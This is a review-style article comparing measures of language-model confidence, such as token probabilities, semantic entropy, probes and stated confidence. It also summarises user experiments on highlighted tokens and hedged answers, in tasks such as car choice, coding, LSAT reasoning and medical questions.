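Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one answer letter. Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 spread theirs more widely, and were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Müller and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models weighed several options in their reasoning, while the others settled on one early. They suspect that differences in training explain this, but couldn't test it. The result for Magistral is the least certain because its reasoning rarely finished, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and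 added a sentence telling the model to answer.

A developer who turns on reasoning may need to switch to another measure of confidence. Welch and colleagues compared the expected calibration error (ECE) of confidence measures on questions about images, in 16 combinations of model and dataset. The answer's token probability was the best-calibrated measure in 13 combinations without reasoning, but agreement between sampled answers was best in 13 when the models used reasoning. For one model on visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised the ECE of the token probability from 0.047 to 0.200.

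Logprobs from a model's reasoning can be as poor at predicting errors as those from its answer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on the reasoning logprobs stayed above 0.8 whether the final answer was right or wrong, and that calibration got worse at later steps.

The timing of a confidence estimate also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence after reasoning, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. Training models to state both improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. A developer deciding whether to send a question to a stronger model needs the estimate made before reasoning, while a user reading the answer needs the one made afterwards.

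### Short answers in free text

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared measures on three sets of short factual questions. Their token-based measure was perplexity, the exponential of minus the average logprob, which ranks answers in the same way as the average logprob. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three sets:

| Measure | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini |
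| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.71–0.81 | 0.68–0.78 | not tested |
| Semantic uncertainty | 0.68–0.78 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Stated percentage | 0.71–0.74 | 0.53–0.66 | 0.74–0.81 |
| P(True) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.54–0.66 | not tested |

Semantic uncertainty here is the same kind of measure as semantic entropy. Perplexity ranked answers better than semantic uncertainty in five of the six comparisons on the two open-weight models, a much better result for token probabilities than Farquhar and colleagues found. But perplexity had the higher ECE in all six, at 0.32 to 0.69 against 0.21 to 0.37. A developer could therefore use perplexity to choose which short answers to check first, but shouldn't show it to users as a percentage. Tao and colleagues counted refusals as zero confidence when they computed AUROC, which may have inflated it for every measure.

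How well stated confidence predicted errors depended heavily on the model and the prompt. On SimpleQA, the hardest of the three sets, GPT-5's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.72 and Claude Sonnet 4's had 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Tao and colleagues then told the models to hedge when uncertain, and used a small model to convert phrases such as "I think" into numbers. Claude's AUROC rose to 0.82, but GPT-5's fell to 0.53. Both models date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

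P(True) did badly in this comparison, but it has done better elsewhere. In tests on models that process sound, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that P(True) and semantic entropy generally beat entropy computed from token probabilities. The ranking was less stable on some of its other tests.

### Long answers

In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues tested four measures on 685,000 longer responses to science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the simplest arithmetic set to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only one of the four measures was well calibrated.

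The models nearly always stated high confidence, whether or not their answers were right, though gpt-oss did somewhat better on hard questions. P(True) was close to 100% for many models because it relies on the same polarised token probabilities as the lettered answers. Claim-conditioned probability, which sorts alternative words by whether they contradict the claim, gave scores that were too low because Müller and colleagues multiplied them over every token. Even an average of 0.99 per token would give a 1,000-token response a score of about 0.00004. The measure was designed for individual claims, so the experiment isn't evidence against using it that way.

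Answer consistency, the share of ten responses that reach the same final answer, was the measure that worked. Nakkiran and colleagues had found good calibration with a similar measure on short answers, mainly in base models. Müller and colleagues found it in post-trained models that wrote long solutions, which are closer to the assistants people use. However, their questions all had a number or a listed option as the answer, which makes responses easy to compare. The measure does not directly apply to a medical explanation with 20 claims, because it has no single final answer.

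*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for locating invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to score each token as the model generates it. For training data, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label the details in thousands of answers as supported or not. A stronger version of the probe also adds a small set of trainable parameters to the model itself.

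The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. In the first three sets, each method scored a name or date by its highest-scoring token.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
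| Stronger probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Perplexity and token entropy predicted errors much better on trivia than on long answers, and semantic entropy had no clear advantage over either. The first two columns are the most relevant to a display that colours words in a chat window.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.71 can still miss most errors. In the long factual answers, perplexity caught 30% of the invented details when false alarms were allowed on 10% of the true ones. If an answer contained 100 names and dates, ten of them invented, a display with that setting would mark 12 details. Only three of those would be invented, and the other seven inventions would be left unmarked. The stronger probe caught 72% at the same false-alarm rate, so the display would mark about 16 details, seven of them invented.

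The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since the researchers trained them on the same kind of imperfect labels that they used to score the long answers. When the researchers inserted 904 known errors into text, the labelling system found 81% of them and also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. But the probes also did well on mathematics, where they had no training and the labels didn't depend on web searches. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the simple probe's lead disappeared for trivia and mathematics, though it kept a clear lead on long answers.

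The researchers don't consider even the stronger probe ready for general use. In a test where the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a token's score was too high, meaningfully reducing errors also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The probes also aren't designed to catch false relationships between real things, such as the wrong author for a real book.

There may still be better ways to use token probabilities. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that averaging token entropies discards useful information about their distribution. Their score combines the average with the highest value and can be calculated from a single response. Including the highest value might help catch one very uncertain name in an otherwise predictable paragraph, but the value can also be high because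 the model could have worded something in several ways.

### Agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching a database, asking the user questions and changing a booking. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 on simulated customer service for a shop and a telecoms company. They averaged each measure over the whole task and checked whether it predicted failure:

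| Model and setting | Success rate | AUROC, token logprobs | AUROC, stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, shop | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecoms | 52% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Kimi K2.5, shop | 45% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecoms | 97% | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The last row is based on very few failures. The correlation with success or failure was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 in telecoms, and even there an organisation relying on either measure would miss many failed tasks.

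Part of the difficulty is that uncertainty early in a task can be a good sign. If an agent is unsure which date a customer wants and asks, the answer removes the uncertainty, but the average uncertainty over the task still includes it. An agent that guesses the date may look more confident. Some uncertainty also comes from the customer or the database, and the agent's token probabilities measure it only indirectly.

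Confidence scores can be calibrated at every step and still not show how likely the whole task is to succeed, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, is right 90% of the time at each one, and reports 90% confidence every time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps will be right only about 35% of the time. If the errors always occur together, so that a task goes entirely right or entirely wrong, all ten will be right 90% of the time. The confidence scores are the same in both cases, so an overseer can't use them to tell which case applies.

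In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Combining results from all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared only late. An auditor should therefore ask for calibration figures at several points in long tasks.

### Cost and access

Sampling several answers is the main alternative to token probabilities for a developer who can see only text, but it uses many tokens. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models wrote an average of 4,194 tokens per response on GPQA, so ten responses would take about 42,000 tokens. The researchers used 40 responses per multiple-choice question because the models judged each of the four options separately, which brings the total to about 168,000 tokens per question.

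Semantic entropy requires comparing the meanings of the sampled answers as well as generating them. Farquhar and colleagues compared each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions. For ten answers, this takes 18 checks if they all agree and can take 90 if they all differ. Oh and colleagues consider repeated sampling too resource-intensive for agents on long tasks. Perplexity and probes need only one response, though probes also need labelled training data.

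Outside researchers can run some of these methods only on open-weight models. Tao and colleagues tested perplexity and P(True) on gpt-oss and Qwen3 but not on GPT-5 or Claude, because commercial interfaces often don't return the necessary probabilities. Some commercial models do return them, so Kumaran could test GPT-4o, and Oh and colleagues could test GPT-4.1. Obeso and colleagues' probes need internal activations, so only the provider can attach one to a closed model while it generates text.

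An outsider can, however, feed a closed model's text into an open model and run a probe on that model. When Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models, AUROC was usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was used on its own model's text. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the larger models had learned facts that the smaller ones hadn't. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the method may work less well on text from the most capable commercial models.

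## Experiments in which users saw highlighted tokens

Token probabilities are often higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but colouring words by probability helps users only if they notice the colours, understand them and make better decisions. Four controlled experiments have compared text coloured this way with plain text, and their results conflict. Highlighting doubled people's accuracy on a question about cars but gave programmers no measurable benefit. It also seemed to make people warier of both good and bad advice, and led people to agree more often with an assistant's medical answers.

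Users over-rely on an assistant when they accept a wrong answer, and under-rely on it when they reject a right one. A fair test of a display has to count both mistakes, because a display that made people distrust everything would eliminate over-reliance.

### Choosing a car

The main result in favour of highlighting comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), which describes two experiments. Participants imagined running a city delivery service and chose between pairs of SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length, measured with all the seats behind the driver folded down.

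In the first experiment, which had no highlighting, 90 people made five choices using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The last choice involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tool tended to mistakenly give the cargo space with the seats up. The right vehicle was picked by 93% of the people with the search engine and 47% of those with the AI tool, yet the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally. Of the 30 people who asked the AI tool only one question about this choice, 23 got a wrong answer, and all 23 accepted it.

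In the second experiment, 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made three choices with a tool built on GPT-3. The researchers went back to this older model because they couldn't get token probabilities for GPT-3.5. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or less, and a third group also saw the other measurements in green. The tool coloured only measurements. For a number above 1, the colour depended on the probability of the token before the decimal point, such as "47" in "47.2".

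The first two choices were easy, and all three groups did well on them. On the third, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement with a low probability. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) give the number of questions people asked in an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*:

| Display | Accuracy on the third choice | Average number of questions asked |
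| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |

Both improvements in accuracy were statistically significant. Guessing between the two vehicles would give 50% accuracy, so the tool's error misled most people who had no warning.

Highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among participants who began with a complete question comparing both vehicles on both measurements, 5 of 24 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second choice, where the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. Among those with plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either choice. The coloured numbers therefore made people more selective about checking, though about half of those 31 participants still didn't check on the third choice.

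With the extra checking, both highlighting groups took longer than the plain-text group on the third choice. The red-and-green group was also slightly slower on the easy choices. The groups' ratings of the tool's reliability and of the overall experience did not differ significantly.

We can draw only limited conclusions because of how the researchers produced the error. They gave GPT-3 the true measurements in hidden instructions for every question except the first about the third choice, so anyone who asked again was questioning a model that had the right figures. An ordinary assistant might repeat its mistake, especially if the mistake came from training. The researchers also arranged for the wrong figures to have low probabilities. In ordinary long answers, as the earlier tests showed, token probabilities can miss most invented details.

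The experiment shows that people can use token highlighting when the highlights mark the errors and checking is easy, but not how often those conditions hold with real assistants. Measurements are also a favourable case for token probabilities, because a figure such as a vehicle's cargo space in cubic feet has one correct value, apart from rounding. A low probability is therefore less likely to reflect a choice between acceptable wordings.

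### Low probability or likely to need editing

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights without arranging for them to fall on the errors. They recruited 30 employees of a large US technology company who had experience programming in Python. Each participant completed three short programming tasks, starting from code written by OpenAI's Codex model. The code always contained mistakes. Participants had ten minutes per task and could run tests on their code at any time.

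Each person did one task with plain code, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which display went with which task.

The researchers first had nine other people correct the same code, six on each task. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. The edit-probability display highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters across the three tasks. The low-probability display highlighted tokens with a probability below 69.4%. The researchers chose this cut-off because it marked almost the same amount of code, 205 characters, so any difference in results between the two displays should come from which tokens they marked.

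| Average result | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Low-probability highlights gave no significant benefit over plain code on any measure. People worked significantly faster with edit highlights than with low-probability highlights, and rated the edit highlights as more useful. Edit highlights also saved time compared with plain code, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the highlights had no effect). The differences in tests passed were not significant, which is unsurprising with 30 people.

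The ten-minute limit probably hid part of the difference in speed. People ran out of time on 70% of tasks with plain code or low-probability highlights, but on only 44% of tasks with edit highlights.

The two displays performed differently because of what they marked. One task was to write a number in base 7, and Codex's only significant mistake was an extra "0" in the output. The edit display marked only that "0", while the low-probability display marked correct words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return". In another task, the low-probability display did not mark a wrong function name or the uncapitalised "true" and "false", which Python doesn't accept. In the remaining task, it marked one of the two errors, but also a comment and some correct code. In general, it tended to mark the beginnings and ends of sections, comparison operators and new variable names. New variable names have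 low probabilities because many names would work.

The researchers also checked whether highlighting a token made people more likely to change it. Of the tokens that the edit display would mark, people left 53.5% unchanged without highlighting and 35.3% with it. For the low-probability display, the shares were 76.8% and 73.9%, so highlighting had little effect. One participant said of the low-probability highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

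This comparison is the best evidence that the choice of highlighted tokens matters, because the code, the people and the amount of colour were the same or nearly the same. However, edit highlighting drew on corrections that six programmers had already made to exactly the same code, which a real coding assistant wouldn't have. The highlights therefore came close to showing users where the correct edits were.

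Outside the experiment, an assistant usually writes code that nobody has corrected yet, so its developer would need a model that can predict edits to programs it hasn't seen. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training one on records of what programmers change in everyday use. Their experiment shows that good predictions could help, but it doesn't show how well such a model would predict edits.

Even accurate highlights may encourage people to stop checking too soon. In the base 7 task, deleting the extra "0" made the program pass every test, but it would still fail on one case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted code with this flaw, compared with three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with plain code. The rates are similar, but people with edit highlights submitted sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05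 for low-probability highlights and 7.53 for plain code. These groups are too small to show whether the highlights caused people to check less.

In interviews afterwards, participants preferred shading to exact probabilities and wanted to adjust the threshold themselves. They also wanted the tool to explain its highlights. One complained of not knowing whether to "delete it or add something to it".

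### Good and bad advice

Unlike programmers, who can usually test whether code works, people who ask for advice often have to decide whether to trust the assistant or their own judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) measured how highlighting affects that decision. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 397 after attention checks. Each participant answered two logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. For each question, participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again.

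The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first saw plain advice, the second saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it, the third saw it with coloured words, and the fourth saw advice that gave arguments for an answer without stating it.

In the coloured version, strong red marked tokens with a logprob below −1 (a probability below about 37%), and lighter pink marked those with a logprob between −1 and −0.5 (about 37% to 61%). The researchers extended the colour to whole words and removed it from articles such as "the" that didn't affect the meaning. Every page of advice explained that red meant "uncertain" and pink meant "slightly uncertain", but didn't mention token probabilities.

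To measure reliance, Bo and colleagues counted only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, because otherwise there was nothing to decide. They then calculated three figures:

$$\text{relative LLM reliance (RLR)} = \frac{\text{times people followed better advice}}{\text{times the advice was better}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance (RSR)} = \frac{\text{times people rejected advice that was no better}}{\text{times the advice was no better}}$$

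$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio (ARR)} = \frac{\text{RLR}}{1-\text{RSR}}$$

"Better" here means better than the person's own first answer. On the LSAT, all wrong options count as equally wrong, so advice that replaces one wrong answer with another is no better. A low RLR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. The third figure compares how often people follow helpful advice with how often they follow unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means that they can't tell the two apart.

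The LSAT questions had five options each, and the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random in equal proportions. The results for three of the four versions were:

| LSAT questions | Plain advice | Coloured words | Reminder to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed helpful advice (RLR) | 66% | 52% | 71% |
| Rejected unhelpful advice (RSR) | 44% | 62% | 56% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.62 |

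People rejected unhelpful advice significantly more often when words were coloured. They also followed helpful advice less often, but neither this drop nor the rise in the ratio was statistically significant. Highlighting therefore reduced over-reliance, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped people tell good advice from bad. If helpful and unhelpful advice were equally common, the share of right decisions would rise only from 55% to 57%.

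The reminder to verify was the only version that significantly improved the ratio. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every piece of advice, so it couldn't help users tell which advice was wrong. The improvement didn't recur in the bean-counting task, so it may not hold for other kinds of question.

A higher ratio isn't always an improvement. Someone who followed 10% of helpful advice and 5% of unhelpful advice would have a ratio of 2, despite missing nine out of ten chances to correct a mistake. Designers should therefore look at RLR and RSR separately as well as at the ratio.

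In the second task, participants looked at photographs of jars containing 403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans. Because people can move part of the way towards a suggested number, the researchers used a measure called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advised number} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 300, receives advice of 500 and settles on 400 has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, people followed helpful advice 91% of the time with plain text and 93% with coloured words. If only a complete or nearly complete move counts, they followed it 47% of the time with plain text and 30% with coloured words, a significant difference. Highlighting seems to have made people hesitate to adopt a number fully, without making them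 ignore it. It did not significantly improve the appropriate reliance ratio at any of the thresholds shown.

Highlighting had other drawbacks. On the LSAT questions, people who saw coloured words gained more confidence when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to. They spent longer on the advice than people who saw it without highlighting. They also rated it significantly lower for accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made them. Highlighting was the only version that scored lower on all three.

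The design may understate how much highlighting can help in ordinary use. Participants couldn't ask follow-up questions and were told not to consult outside sources, so someone who doubted a coloured word could only think harder about it. The researchers also manipulated which answer the advice recommended. When a model generates an argument for an answer that someone else chose, its token probabilities may not reflect the uncertainty there would have been if the model had chosen the answer itself.

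### Medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues, whose display of red-shaded words was described earlier, gave people more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web from the same page. All 192 lived in the United States, none had a medical job, and most had a university degree. They answered the same eight yes/no questions, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug spironolactone for acne. GPT-4o mini's answers, written in advance, were right on four questions and wrong on the other four.

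The 48 people who saw shaded words agreed with the assistant 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the 48 who saw plain text. Their accuracy was 64.8%, not significantly different from the plain-text group's 65.7%. Because half of the assistant's answers were wrong, agreeing with it more often could improve accuracy only if the additional agreement was mostly with correct answers.

The paper contains two sets of estimates of how often people agreed with right and wrong answers. One comes from analysing each display separately, and the other from a statistical model that includes all the displays:

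| Agreement with the assistant | Plain text | Shaded words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers, separate analyses | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Wrong answers, separate analyses | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| Right answers, combined model | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers, combined model | 51.7% | 57.3% |

Shading seems to have increased agreement in general, whether answers were right or wrong. In the combined model, agreement rose by about 6 points for both, and the effect of the answer's correctness did not differ significantly between displays. In the separate analyses, agreement rose by 11 points for wrong answers and 6 points for right ones, which suggests that shading mostly increased over-reliance, but that conclusion is less safe.

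Even that finding needs replication, because the overall rise of 5.6 points was only just statistically significant and the researchers compared several displays on about ten measures. With that many comparisons, one or two borderline results could easily arise by chance.

If the effect is real, it may occur because people treat unshaded words as safe. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that token-level shading provides "local reassurance", although they didn't test this directly. Such reassurance would be misleading because of how the answers are written. The answer about spironolactone begins by wrongly stating that the drug is approved, then explains why for two paragraphs. The central error is in effect a missing "not", and the explanation may look confident simply because it follows from that statement.

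Some participants used the shading as a warning. One said, "When there was a lot of red-marked words… I wanted to double check." Others found the colours distracting and called them "visual noise". People who saw shaded words did not click links or search the web significantly less than people who saw plain text, so the rise in agreement doesn't seem to come from a decline in checking.

The experiment also tested a single uncertainty score for the whole answer and a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. Neither changed overall agreement significantly, and both made people less confident in their own answers. People with the diagram also searched the web and clicked links less often. The shading was more detailed than these two displays, but it also looked different and used token probabilities instead of the model's stated uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether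 finer detail causes more agreement. The comparison between shaded and plain text avoids this problem because only the shading and its controls were added.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What the colours marked | How people could check | Main effect of token highlighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Measurements only | Ask again, with correct figures available | Accuracy rose from 26% to 53–58% on the hard choice |
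| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Any code token below 69.4% | Run the code and its tests | No significant benefit |
| Bo and colleagues | Most words below 61%, in two shades | Think again | Less over-reliance, but no clear gain in appropriate reliance |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Any word, with an adjustable threshold | Follow links or search the web | More agreement, with no gain in accuracy |

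The best-supported explanation is that highlighting helps when it marks the words that are in error. In the car experiment, the researchers made sure that it did. In the programming experiment, people worked faster when the colours marked likely edits than when they marked low probabilities. The LSAT and medical experiments fit this explanation less directly, because the papers don't measure how often the coloured words contained the error. Those errors would also be hard to locate in particular words. An LSAT argument may go wrong because one step doesn't follow from another, even if each word is a natural choice.

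Restricting the colours to measurements may have helped too. An answer about cars contains only a few numbers, and users can look them up. The programmers also saw highlights on ordinary keywords, and some found the number of marks overwhelming. Nobody has compared coloured numbers with coloured text in the same task. A developer could easily do so by colouring only names, dates and quantities in one version of a product and every low-probability word in another.

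Ease of checking probably also explains part of the car result. Participants could easily ask a second question, and it usually gave the right figures. Checking the medical answers was harder, because people had to find a reliable source and understand it. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident in them, but got only half of them right. The programmers could run tests at any time, but low-probability highlights still didn't help them, so easy checking isn't enough if the highlights direct people to the wrong place.

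A warning is also more useful when there are fewer possible answers. With two vehicles, someone who learns that the tool's choice is wrong knows the right one. An LSAT question has five options, so rejecting the advice still leaves four. But the medical questions had only two possible answers and highlighting didn't improve accuracy there, so the number of answers can't be the main reason for the difference.

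None of the experiments varied what researchers told people about the colours, so the effect of those explanations is harder to judge. Bo and colleagues told participants that red words were "uncertain", which readers could easily take to mean the claim was doubtful. Some people answering medical questions said they didn't understand where the uncertainty figures came from. A short explanation that low probability can reflect a choice of wording might stop some readers from rejecting good advice, but it couldn't help them identify which low-probability words were wrong.

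The assistants' error rates matter as well. The LSAT advice and the medical answers were wrong half the time, and all of the code contained mistakes. Researchers need plenty of errors to measure over-reliance, but such high rates make general caution look more useful than it would be with a good assistant. The LSAT results show how much this could matter. The table gives right decisions among cases in which the user and the assistant disagree, assuming that people would react as they did in the experiment:

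| Share of disagreements in which the advice is unhelpful | Right decisions, plain advice | Right decisions, coloured words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 55% | 57% |
| 30% | 59% | 55% |
| 10% | 64% | 53% |

With these figures, highlighting helps only if the advice is unhelpful in more than about 44% of disagreements. This threshold is uncertain because the fall in people's use of helpful advice wasn't statistically significant, and people might also learn to trust an assistant that is usually right. But if highlighting mainly makes people more cautious, it does more harm as assistants improve. Selective warnings have less of this problem. In the car experiment, most people with highlighting still accepted the tool's answer without a follow-up when it was right.

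Each experiment used a different model (GPT-3, Codex, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini), which may also have affected the results. None of these is a reasoning model. Reasoning tends to push the final answer's probability close to 100%, so a display using the thresholds from these experiments might leave even a wrong answer uncoloured. Users who take uncoloured text as a sign of reliability would then be more likely to accept the wrong answer.

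## Experiments with other ways of showing confidence

Users who see coloured tokens have to work out what a low probability means. A designer can instead present the model's confidence in another form, such as a hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."), a colour for a whole phrase, or a ranked list of claims to check. Experiments suggest that these forms can help people see which answers to doubt. They improve people's own answers less reliably, partly because someone who doubts an answer still has to find a better one.

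### Turning probabilities into words

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of translating token probabilities. The researchers had 301 people in the United States read a model's answer with its explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right, then compared these estimates with the model's confidence. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions, and as P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is true, for trivia questions.

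In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models normally write. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

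The token probabilities therefore contained useful information that readers couldn't get from the prose. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In the second experiment, the researchers rewrote the explanations for another 179 people. Each one began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in a long version, a short version or a version with no reasons. Readers were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the opening phrase and the answer.

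The wording in this experiment didn't depend on the model's confidence, so the researchers simulated an assistant whose wording did. They used two thresholds to divide the model's confidence into low, medium and high, and kept only the ratings in which the phrase shown matched the confidence level. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the true accuracy than in the first experiment, and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

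A real assistant might do better than the simulation, because its users would see matching phrases every time and could learn to rely on them. However, the researchers chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly. Many post-trained models give almost every answer a probability close to 100%, so the same rule would print "I am sure" nearly every time.

Judging the model better didn't help people answer more accurately. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also picked an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. Their accuracy was almost the same as the model's (51% against 52% for GPT-3.5), and it didn't improve in the subset with matching phrases. When people rejected the model's answer, they had little except their own knowledge to rely on, and their own choice was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to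 the same questions.

### Hedges as a reason to check

Hedges may be more useful when people can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes/no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the AI's eight answers were wrong.

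One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). The software chose at random which answers to hedge, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones. A fourth group had no AI answers.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
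| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. Because the hedges were placed at random, they couldn't have helped anyone identify the wrong answers, so the improvement must have come from greater caution. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also seem to have become warier of unhedged answers. When an unhedged answer was wrong, they got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never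 saw hedges.

Hedges can make people less accurate when the assistant is right. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% on wrong AI answers but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% on right ones. With those figures, adding hedges at random improves overall accuracy only if the assistant is wrong more than about 43% of the time, or about 31% for first-person hedges. Both thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, and neither group did worse on right answers than the group without hedges. Still, a current assistant answering ordinary questions is probably wrong much less often than either threshold, so its hedges would need to appear mainly on wrong answers to help overall.

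People without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, were the most accurate and also the fastest, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for people who saw answers without hedges. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so this result is weak evidence against assistants in general, but it shows that the hedges removed only part of the over-reliance.

In the similar medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shaded words increased agreement with the assistant, while the overall score and the reasoning diagram made no significant difference. A hedge at the start of an answer may work better than shading because it applies to the whole answer, whereas shading marks individual words and leaves the unshaded words looking safe. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different participants and AI answers.

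Providers may be reluctant to use the wording that worked best, because people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). One participant called the answers "very non-committal".

### Learning what a hedge means

If an assistant's hedges matched its accuracy, users could be cautious only where necessary. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a game about obscure capital cities to test whether people would learn to use such hedges. An assistant called Marvin suggested an answer, and the player either relied on it or chose to look the answer up later. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with zero.

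In a preliminary test, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer. They relied on both confident openings, such as "I'm certain it's", and plain ones, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, but on hedged openings about 10% of the time. If an assistant hedges some of its answers, users may therefore take the rest as certain.

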